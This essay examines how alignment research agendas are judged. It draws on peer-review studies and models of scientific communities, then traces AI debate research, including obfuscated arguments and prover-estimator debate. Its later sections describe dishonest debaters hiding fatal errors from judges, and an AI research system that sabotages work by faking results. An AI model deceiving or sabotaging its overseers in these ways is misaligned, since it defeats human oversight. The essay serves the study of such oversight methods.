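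A veto reverses the problem, since one overly pessimistic person can block something good. Which problem applies to alignment depends on the decision. If ten funders judge an agenda independently at the error rates above, and any one of them can pay for it, almost all good agendas will be funded, but so will 99.9% of bad ones. If all ten must approve, the figures in the table apply. Most research is somewhere in between, because a small project needs one willing funder while a large one may need a laboratory's computing power and the approval of several managers.

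Relying on a method, by contrast, is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. Any one of several companies can release a system because it trusts a bad method, and everyone bears the risk. Giving outsiders a veto is a reasonable remedy in this case.

### Two pleas for tolerance

Chris Leong argues against dismissing methods because they look too simple to work. In *Retroactive funding for Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, Leong hoped the original post would encourage more people to try technical work instead of giving up. The post's main evidence was a list of recent advances that used surprisingly simple tools. Researchers had steered a model by adding to its internal activity, much as in representation engineering, and had detected lies by asking a model unrelated follow-up questions and feeding the answers to a basic statistical classifier. Many people had also expected AI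 systems to take instructions too literally, a problem OpenAI largely overcame in language models by training them on human feedback.

Leong suggested that simple methods work because neural networks seem to store many concepts as directions in their internal activity, which simple tools can find. But Leong conceded that all these methods were still very far from what people would need.

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, objected that the post avoided the questions sceptics would dispute, such as whether the methods scale, whether they also make AI more capable, and whether they would stop a deliberately deceptive model. Leong accepted that some of the methods might work well enough for people to rely on them and then fail. Another reader pointed to new results that cast doubt on contrast-consistent search, one of the post's examples. A third thought the field had been lucky that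 language models are fairly well behaved by default, and that this might change once developers trained them to plan. When Leong asked for payment for the post, Bloom added that the field was not short of ambitious, optimistic people.

Leong's list answers the objection that simple methods never work, but it can't show how often they succeed, because nobody listed the ones that failed. Leong is also a little inconsistent. The post warns readers not to assume that someone would already have found any simple solution, but it assumes this about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, because those problems have been around for longer. That reason has some merit, but relying on it is the kind of quick dismissal that Leong wanted people to distrust.

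Adam Shimi, then at the alignment start-up Conjecture, would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but wants more work on many of them (*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, 2022). Copernicus's model of the planets eventually replaced Ptolemy's, although it at first predicted their positions less well. The mathematician Goro Shimura said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction", and their conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Shimi concludes that people should ask what a weak idea might lead to, as well as what is wrong with it.

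Shimi gives a doubt and a benefit for each of seven agendas. On brainlike-AGI safety, for example, Shimi doubts that anyone will build brainlike AI before other kinds, but thinks the research has found a good way to bring results from neuroscience into alignment. Naming a specific benefit is more useful than general encouragement because it shows which part is worth keeping if the rest fails.

One commenter agreed that variety was valuable, but feared that people who aimed for it would produce wacky ideas and give up on careful thinking too early. The commenter added that plenty of garbage had also looked like garbage at the start. A more serious objection is that the odd ideas in the history of science solved some important problem, whereas alignment researchers have to solve a particular one. Shimi's examples are open to this objection because they all come from ideas that proved fruitful.

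Another commenter said that some problems have no solution, and that a field where everyone assumes otherwise is making a badly unbalanced bet. The commenter argued that a few people should try to prove that alignment is impossible. Shimi replied privately that such arguments were welcome. They would also help the tolerant side, because a proof would free people to work on something else.

### Unfinished or impossible

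These disputes get confused when people use "flaw" for two different things. A flaw may affect every version of an agenda that keeps its central idea, in which case the agenda can't work, or it may show only that the present version is incomplete. To tell which kind they have found, critics need to identify the part of the idea that causes the problem and explain whether it could be changed without abandoning the idea.

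Even when a proof shows that one method can't work, another method may still achieve the goal. Mathematicians have proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree, but anyone who just needs the numbers can still calculate the solutions to as many decimal places as they like.

Most objections to alignment agendas are much weaker than that proof. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, told Wentworth that the newcomers' ideas about using AI to align AI were not bad, but were "entire research topics" that nobody yet knew how to turn into solutions. Anyone who judges them as solutions will correctly find that they fail, but will learn little about whether to study them. Some objections are also hard to classify at first. Critics of debate argue that a dishonest debater could hide an error in an argument too large for anyone to search, and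 it takes research to find out whether a different form of debate would prevent this.

An unfinished agenda can still deserve rejection. Its supporters may have no idea how to repair it, or the repair may take longer than the time available, so they would do more good working on something else. But this is a judgement about how best to use their time, and it changes when somebody thinks of a repair or the work comes to require less effort. If a critic instead records it as proof that the agenda fails, later researchers have no reason to look again.

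## What science shows about rejecting good ideas

The veto example used invented error rates, because nobody knows how often critics misjudge alignment agendas. We have better data on science as a whole. Journals and conferences reject thousands of papers a year, and many of them appear elsewhere, so researchers can check how the rejected work turned out. Researchers can also give the same papers to two sets of reviewers and count how often the two sets disagree.

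### What became of rejected papers

*Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) describes how Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. Editors accepted 62 and rejected 946. Eventually 808 of the manuscripts were published, and the three journals had rejected the 14 that became the most cited. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

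This result doesn't show that editors are biased against outstanding work. The 62 manuscripts they accepted were less than 8% of those eventually published. If they had picked 62 of those at random, they would have accepted one of the top 14 on average, with about a one-in-three chance of missing them all. The result does suggest that the editors' skill didn't extend to the very best manuscripts. They clearly had some skill lower down, since manuscripts with worse review scores drew fewer citations, and those rejected without review drew fewer than those that reached reviewers.

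Citations are also a questionable test of whether an editor made a mistake. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, replied as executive editor of the *BMJ*, one of the three journals, that its editors select papers for their likely effect on clinical practice and breadth of interest rather than for citations. She also separated two jobs that people lump together as peer review, with reviewers checking whether the work is sound and editors choosing what suits their readers. An editor can therefore reasonably reject a sound paper. Still, the editor's choice is the least dependable part of the process. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a single editor usually makes it quickly, often from the title, the abstract and a brief look, and several editors at one journal who independently screened the same submissions agreed only modestly.

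Evidence from ecology is more favorable to editors. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journal that eventually published them, which controls for the journal's prestige. On average, the rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the same journal. By this measure, most rejections were reasonable, and the serious mistakes involved a few exceptional papers. But a few such mistakes can account for most of the lost value. An editor who rejects 99 papers worth 1 each and one paper worth 200 is right 99% of the time but gives up two-thirds of the total value.

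### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether its decisions depend on who makes them. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the other committee rejected about half of those.

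*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the test with 882 papers at the 2021 conference. Two committees reviewed each paper, and neither knew about the other. They disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted the same number at random. A paper accepted by one committee had a 50.6% chance of rejection by the other, while a rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance. Rejections look more reliable than acceptances mostly because rejection is so common. A committee choosing at random would have accepted only 22.7% of the papers the other rejected.

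The 2021 data also show what stricter or looser standards would have done:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, if both chose at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The top row covers only the papers that committees chose to highlight at the conference. It exaggerates the problem somewhat, because committees chose those papers for broad interest as well as quality. But the other rows follow the same pattern. As the standard rises, the selection depends more on who judges the papers, and its advantage over a lottery shrinks. Raising the acceptance rate from 22.7% to 34.4% would have kept that advantage about the same in relative terms.

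There is little sign that the growth of the field has made this worse. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used public data from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to estimate that roughly a fifth to a quarter of decisions would change with different reviewers. That share showed no robust trend between 2017 and 2025.

Much of the disagreement between reviewers is difference of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the 2014 scores for how harsh each reviewer was, and found that half of the remaining variation came from views that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Seven years later they looked up citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, there was a weak correlation (0.22), and one of those papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers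 were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That may be a little harsh, because nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies.

Cortes and Lawrence also warn against trying to remove the inconsistency. Two committees that both chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly but choose badly. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, they should make different ones, so that no single kind of paper is always rejected. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared at another venue. Their authors could submit them to other reviewers, but trying again is much harder for someone whose project only one funder would consider.

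### Novel proposals and discouraging scores

Repeated attempts may even out random errors, but not errors that lean in one direction. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias in a grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The team recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers from inside and outside that field, and asked each to score 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, with the names removed. To measure novelty, they had a librarian tag every proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

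A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but a lot lowered it. A straight line fitted to the data put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one, and most of that drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. This estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, because the researchers had enough information to adjust for track records only for applicants who worked at the host university.

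Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down. The spread of the scores is some evidence against this, though not decisive. Novel research should produce more big successes and more failures, yet the reviewers' scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than their scores for ordinary ones. The reviewers may not have been able to recognize the potential successes at all.

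The team's other main result is more reliable because they could assign reviewers at random. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more of a proposal's problems. That probably makes them better at choosing between proposals in their own field, but it can mislead a funder who compares fields. A field assessed by its own specialists will look weaker than an equally promising field assessed by outsiders.

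*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how reviewers respond to each other's scores. In two competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 medical proposals. Most then saw scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other reviewers, and could revise their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

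Some of this gap could come from the design, because a reviewer who has already given a top score can only be shown lower ones. Among reviewers who started with a middling score, the simplest comparison gives a cut of 0.63 after seeing lower scores and a rise of 0.56 after seeing higher ones, which is almost no gap. The gap widens to a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51 when the analysis compares each reviewer's responses across proposals. So the bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

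Judging by their written explanations, reviewers who saw lower scores went back to the proposal and found more weaknesses in it, while those who saw similar or higher scores more often wrote that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with the others. In the 160 cases where the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real opinions, reviewers lowered 40 scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. These changes would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other, whereas a uniform drop would have left the ranking as it was.

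Lane and colleagues infer that reviewers worry more about false positives than about false negatives. Worley recommends the same preference, but these reviewers seem to have applied it without estimating how much harm either error would do. Each false positive would have wasted a grant of at most $50,000. The study didn't follow the projects, so nobody knows whether the new winners were worse than the ones they replaced.

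### What review scores can predict

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) came to a more favourable view of reviewers. They examined more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. As Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* explains, they controlled for applicants' previous accomplishments, because reviewers who simply favoured successful scientists would add nothing to what a funder could learn from a CV. Scores still predicted results. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

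Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. Among the 102,740 grants that reviewers had ranked in the top 20%, they found that scores predicted poorly how productive a grant would be. The NIH was by then funding fewer than one in six applications, so nearly all its hardest decisions fell within that range.

The two findings are compatible, because scores can separate strong applications from weak ones over a wide range and still fail to rank the strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence found roughly this pattern in conference papers. Neither analysis provides much evidence about false negatives, because both cover only funded research, and applications that the NIH refused have no grant results to count.

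Fang and Casadevall have proposed that reviewers remove the weak applications and funders choose among the rest by lottery. This would save the effort that panels now spend on distinctions they can't reliably make. It would also give unusual ideas a fair chance if they passed the first stage, though Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would sometimes remove them there.

### How a community can drop the better method for good

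An author can recover from one unlucky review. The damage is more lasting when everyone hears the same discouraging result and stops collecting the evidence that would correct it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) studied this danger with a simple model. Scientists choose between two methods, one of which succeeds slightly more often, and they don't know which. Each round has four steps:

1. Each scientist uses whichever method they currently think is better.
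2. Each runs a batch of trials with it and counts the successes.
3. Each sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Each updates their estimates, and the next round begins.

In this model, nobody tests a method they think is worse. If everybody comes to think the same method is worse, nobody will ever gather more evidence about it.

Suppose everyone knows an old method works 50% of the time. A new one works 60% of the time, but three scientists have only rough impressions of it. Ana's impression is equivalent to having seen 6 successes in 10 trials, Ben's to 11 in 20, and Chloe's to 4 in 10. So Ana and Ben try the new method 10 times each, while Chloe stays with the old one. Ana is unlucky and gets 3 successes, and Ben gets 5.

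If all three share everything, each adds 8 successes in 20 trials to what they believed before. If Ana and Ben are not in contact with each other but both are in contact with Chloe, then Ana and Ben each add only their own ten trials:

| | Estimate before the round | After it, if everyone shares | After it, if Ana and Ben are not in contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 6/10 = 60% | 14/30 = 47% | 9/20 = 45% |
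| Ben | 11/20 = 55% | 19/40 = 48% | 16/30 = 53% |
| Chloe | 4/10 = 40% | 12/30 = 40% | 12/30 = 40% |

With full sharing, all three now rate the new method below 50%, so they use the old one in every later round, even though the new one is better. Nobody reasoned badly, since each of them weighed all the available evidence and chose what looked best.

In the other community, Ben never hears about Ana's bad luck and keeps using the new method. If he now gets the expected six successes in every ten trials, Chloe's estimate rises to 45%, 48%, 50% and then 51%, and she switches to the new method. Ana sees Chloe's results and returns to it two rounds later. The community recovers because Ben, not knowing about Ana's results, kept producing evidence about the new method.

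Such an early collapse is also much more likely in the community with full sharing. There, Ana and Ben both give up if they have eight or fewer successes between them, which happens 5.7% of the time. If they are not in contact, both give up only if each has a very bad round, which happens 0.3% of the time.

Zollman ran simulations of larger communities and found the same trade-off. Communities in which everyone saw all the results settled on a method faster than those arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, but they were more likely to settle on the worse method. The ring was more reliable because its members spent some time using different methods. Stubbornness can also preserve this variety, since scientists who start with strong opinions don't abandon a method after one batch of bad results. But a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected can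 stay divided long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

### Peptic ulcers

Zollman's real-world example is the peptic ulcer, a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors had two explanations for ulcers: too much acid and bacterial infection. In 1940, two researchers reported finding spiral-shaped bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined. In 1954, the American doctor E. D. Palmer published a much larger study of biopsies from 1,180 patients. He found no such bacteria and concluded that the earlier sightings were due to contamination.

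Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation for ulcers, and for about three decades doctors treated ulcers mainly by reducing acid. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed bacteria in stomach biopsies. He and Barry Marshall linked a species now called *Helicobacter pylori* to ulcers, and in 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach. Antibiotics turned out to cure most ulcer patients who had the bacteria, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

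This case passes all three tests for vindication. As in the model, one well-known negative result reached nearly everyone, and few people kept looking.

Palmer's mistake had a different cause from the one in the model. In the model, a method looks bad through bad luck, but bad luck can't explain Palmer's result. If a third of his patients had been infected, the chance of missing them all by accident would have been about 1 in 10^208. He probably missed the bacteria because he used a common stain that shows them poorly, instead of the silver stain that makes them easy to see. A study of ten thousand patients with the same stain would have been just as wrong, and more convincing because of its size.

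Palmer's study was persuasive because it was large, but size protects only against chance. The philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer (2014) argue that the study had more influence than its rigour justified, and that the bacterial explanation was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. They don't claim that doctors of the time should have believed it. A few laboratories using other stains would have been enough to find the error, and everyone else could have gone on treating acid.

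### When shared results do little harm

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) ran Zollman's model with many different settings to test how far his finding depends on the numbers he chose. They found that full sharing did noticeable harm only when the problem was hard to learn about, because there were few scientists, small batches of trials, or two methods with nearly the same success rate. In the other cases, well-connected communities were about as reliable as sparse ones, and faster.

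For example, if each of the three scientists ran 100 trials per round instead of ten, an unlucky first round would make the fully sharing community abandon the new method about 0.1% of the time, instead of 5.7%. Cutting contact between Ana and Ben would then prevent almost nothing, but it would still slow the spread of good results.

The reply weakens the case for restricting communication, and Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor doubt that such models can safely guide real communities. Some real research does fall within the difficult range, since a small field with few experiments and noisy results has the features that make early collapse likely. But when two methods are nearly as good as each other, the community loses little by settling on the slightly worse one. The worrying mistakes are those where the difference is large and the evidence is thin or, as with ulcers, misleading in a way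 that more of the same evidence would not reveal.

Another remedy, simpler than secrecy, is for one person to keep testing the unpopular method and tell everyone the results. That is enough to prevent the collapse, which happens in the model because nobody tests that method. A funder can pay for this testing directly, but it is hard to know which unpopular methods deserve it, and when.

### Which option to try first

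The economist Martin Weitzman (1979) found an exact answer for one version of this problem. Someone faces several options with uncertain payoffs. Trying an option costs something and reveals what it is worth, and at the end the person keeps only the best one found. Weitzman gave each option an index, z, which solves:

cost of a trial = average amount by which the payoff exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero

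An option's index is the amount a person would already need to have for trying that option to be just worth its cost. Weitzman proved that the best plan is to try options from the highest index to the lowest, stopping once the best result so far is higher than every remaining index.

Suppose each trial costs $1. A long shot has a 10% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing, while a safe option is certain to pay $50. The long shot's index, z, solves 1 = 0.1 × (100 − z), which gives 90. The safe option's index solves 1 = 50 − z, which gives 49. The long shot should therefore be tried first, even though its average payoff is $10 and the safe option's is $50. If it fails, the safe option is still available, so the attempt has cost only $1.

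| Plan | Average result after costs |
| --- | --- |
| Long shot only | 9 |
| Safe option only | 49 |
| Safe option, then long shot | 53 |
| Long shot, then safe option if it fails | 53.1 |
| Both at once | 53 |

Ranking options by their average payoff would put the long shot last and might leave it out, and leaving it out would lose about four points. A panel makes this mistake if it averages its scores and funds the highest averages first, because an average hides the small chance of something excellent. The order matters much less, since trying the long shot first gives only a 10% chance of skipping the second trial, which is worth 0.1 points.

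That advantage is so small that a slight shortage of time reverses it. If there is time for only one trial, the safe option yields 49 on average and the long shot yields 9. Let t be the chance of getting a second trial. Starting with the long shot yields 9 + 44.1t on average, and starting with the safe option yields 49 + 4t, so the long shot should go first only if t is above 99.75%. Someone with even a 1% chance of being cut off after one trial should start with the safe option. This matters to any field that could run out of time, as alignment might.

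A higher cost per trial can also change the order. If each trial cost 6, the long shot's index would fall to 40 and the safe option's to 44, so the safe option would go first. Once it had yielded 50, the long shot would not be worth trying. Long shots are therefore attractive when testing them takes little time and effort. An idea that takes a year and a large team to check needs a much larger potential payoff than one that takes a week.

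Weitzman's rule also assumes that people know the odds, that the options are unrelated, and that one trial settles what an option is worth. Each of these is rarely true in science. Palmer's study would count under the rule as a trial that the bacterial explanation failed, and researchers would have been right to move on, because the rule doesn't allow for a trial that gives the wrong answer.

### Spreading researchers across approaches

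Trying both options at once does almost as well as the best sequence, and it needs no second round. A community of scientists can do this easily because it has many members. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) pointed out that it can therefore make sense for some of them to work on an approach that everyone agrees is less promising.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two independent approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable and approach B has a 30% chance. If an approach is workable, each person on it has an independent 30% chance of getting it to work in the time available.

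| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 61.4% |
| 8 | 2 | 63.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.4% |

All ten would be right that A is twice as likely to be workable as B, but if they all worked on A as a result, the community would do worse than with any other split in the table. The tenth person on A adds only 0.7 percentage points, because nine others are already there, but would add 3.8 points as the first person on B. An equal split isn't best either, since B is the weaker approach.

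Kitcher made the surprising claim that selfish scientists might divide themselves well between approaches without anyone organising it. Suppose everyone on a successful approach has an equal chance at the credit, and ignore cases where both approaches succeed. If all ten scientists work on A, each has a 5.8% chance of the credit, while the first to move to B would have a 9% chance. People keep moving until eight are on A and two are on B, when nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is then 63.2%, less than a percentage point below the best possible.

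Michael Strevens (2003) argued that science's custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first is a good way to spread researchers across different approaches. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so rewarding only the first encourages researchers to work where they are likely to make a difference. If they earned the same salary whichever approach they chose, they would have no reason to leave the more popular one.

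Both arguments depend on scientists being able to act on these incentives. A researcher willing to work on approach B for a 9% chance at the credit still needs funding. If one panel scores all the proposals and funds those with the highest scores, and its members agree that A is more promising, it may fund ten people on A, even if the researchers have judged the odds well. To avoid this, the panel would have to judge each proposal by how much it adds to those already chosen.

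## Two agendas set back by adverse findings: AI debate and sparse autoencoders

Two well-known alignment agendas have each had a specific bad result that others could examine. In 2020, researchers testing AI debate found a way for a dishonest debater to win. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler tool. Work on both agendas continued, so we can see how well the objections have held up, even though nobody has reviewed a whole agenda twice, as NeurIPS did with its papers.

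### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question while a human judge picks the winner. The judge may understand far less than either system. They hoped each debater would attack the weakest point in the other's argument, so that the dispute would narrow to something the judge could check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls library code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. The judge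 then only has to check which version the company runs.

This could greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If the debaters split every claim into ten smaller ones, six times over, they end up with a million claims, and the judge checks only one. But at each step, the honest debater has to know which of the ten claims to attack. The 2018 analysis took this for granted because it assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

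### An error that neither side can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on debates in which people played the debaters and the judge. They had fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments", which they thought might seriously limit both debate and iterated amplification.

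For example, suppose the question is whether a huge number is prime, and it is really the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and RSA encryption depends on that being impractical.

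The honest debater can therefore only guess which claim is false. If one claim in ten is false at each of six levels, the debater will guess right at every level in one debate in a million.

A judge could refuse to believe any large argument that might hide an error like this. The liar would then lose, but so would an honest debater whose true argument had the same structure. Theorists describe this as a choice between soundness, meaning that false answers lose, and completeness, meaning that true answers win. Obfuscated arguments make it hard to have both.

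### How much the work slowed

Work on debate slowed less than one might expect after such a result. If experiments paused after 2020, they did so for a year or two. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. In two studies from 2022, short debates between people failed to make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, skilled human debaters helped judges, but GPT-4 did not. Experiments in 2024 had good results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and mixed results otherwise.

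Theoretical work on debate also continued. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with vastly more. However, the debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge, which gives up most of the saving that made debate attractive. The AI researcher Sam Bowman described debate between AIs with human moderators as his group's main agenda in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*.

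Irving kept working on debate at UK AISI and has since co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that emphasises alignment theory. These examples can't show how many people quietly lost interest in debate. But nobody had the power to end the agenda, and several of the people who best understood its main flaw continued to work on it.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

The most direct response to the problem came in June 2025. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, described a debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely things are to be true:

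1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim. Alice breaks it down in turn, and Bob estimates the new pieces.
5. The judge checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his earlier one. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points, and if not, she loses points. She gets nothing for saying that the estimate was right.
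6. The debate continues like this until the last round, when the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true and scores Alice's prediction against that.

Bob's score is Alice's with the sign reversed. The points at stake more than double each round. If they triple, for example, the first four rounds are worth 3, 9, 27 and 81 points. This protects an honest Alice from a Bob who lies consistently. She may lose the first three rounds and be 39 points down, but eventually either Bob has to give a true estimate or the judge gives the true answer. If that happens in the fourth round, she wins 81 points and comes out ahead.

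Suppose that Alice is lying and exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob had to name the false subclaim under the old rules, but the new rules let him say that one of the ten is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false. This correctly implies that Alice's main claim is false.

Alice has no good reply. In the full version of the rules, her points depend on how far off Bob was. If she says his 90% estimate for some subclaim is too low, she will gain 0.1 the nine times out of ten she is right and lose 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

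### Why the arguments have to be stable

Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and that the main claim depends on all of them. Bob again says that one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one. This time he is completely wrong about the main claim, but he is only ten percentage points wrong about each subclaim, so Alice gains very little by challenging him. The judge cannot tell from either debater's behaviour whether Alice is honest or lying.

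Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore require honest arguments to be stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be flawed to overturn her claim, so Bob would have to underestimate the chance that each supporting study is sound by about 26 percentage points on average. Alice could easily catch an error that large. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, one flawed study would be enough to overturn her claim, and Bob could deny it by underestimating each study's chance by only two points.

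Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever a claim rests on enough independent pieces of evidence. They did not show that most important questions have such evidence. Without it, their rules are still safe, because Alice gains nothing by lying, but she may lose even when she is honest.

The original proof also contained a mistake. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, but the main theorem needed a definition based on each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the repaired version appeared in July 2026. The main idea survived, but anyone who had declared debate vindicated in 2025 would have been relying on a faulty proof.

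Even the corrected theorem is some way from a training method. Bob's allowed computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can make only a few at a time. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Constructing that strategy the way the proof does requires knowing the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

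### Barnes's response

In the comments on the 2025 post, Beth Barnes called the technical work impressive but did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She also thought the paper's title was misleading because it mentions avoiding obfuscation.

Barnes saw two ways the problem might turn out not to matter. It might rarely arise in practice, because dishonest arguments of this kind are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find short, stable arguments. Or somebody might invent rules for identifying when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 report. She also considered the stability requirement quite strong, since it rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

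Irving agreed. He added that later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem, and that his team wanted to run more debates with people and build sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted those experiments to test whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, not merely whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin.

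Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, pressed Barnes to explain. He thought the new result should change most people's minds because it showed that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way, since a judge can always stay safe by ignoring suspicious arguments. They seem to agree about the mathematics, but they disagree about how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

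Irving conceded two further limits. The debaters have to be about equally capable, because a much stronger Alice could hide things from Bob. And if human judges are systematically wrong, the debaters may learn to give the answers the judges wrongly prefer.

### A simpler protocol and a proof of its limits

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one subclaim to examine further.

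Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her, when fewer than half do. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of the papers, so if Bob picks at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. If the debate goes three levels deep, the chance that he picks a false claim at every level is at least 1 in 64. About 290 debates would then give him a 99% chance of catching her. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

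Li and colleagues' protocol works for the same problems as the 2025 one, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better on these problems if people only give verdicts on individual claims, as all the earlier theory assumes. Under that assumption, an argument that could fail at any one of a great many steps requires a great deal of searching, which strengthens the 2020 finding. To get round it, researchers would have to find some further structure in human judgement that debaters can use.

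### The safety case and the newer experiments

In 2025, UK AISI set out what it would take to rely on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses an AI system to do research and worries that the system might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the system through debate and then has to defend four claims:

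- The system has become good at debating.
- Being good at debating means that it is mostly honest.
- It will stay honest while the company is using it.
- The company can tolerate the occasional mistake.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. The sketch includes no claim that any existing system meets these conditions, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write in a 2026 paper that it still has many holes to fill. Its main use so far is to organise research. According to *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, UK AISI breaks the case into separate assumptions so that many people can work on them in parallel.

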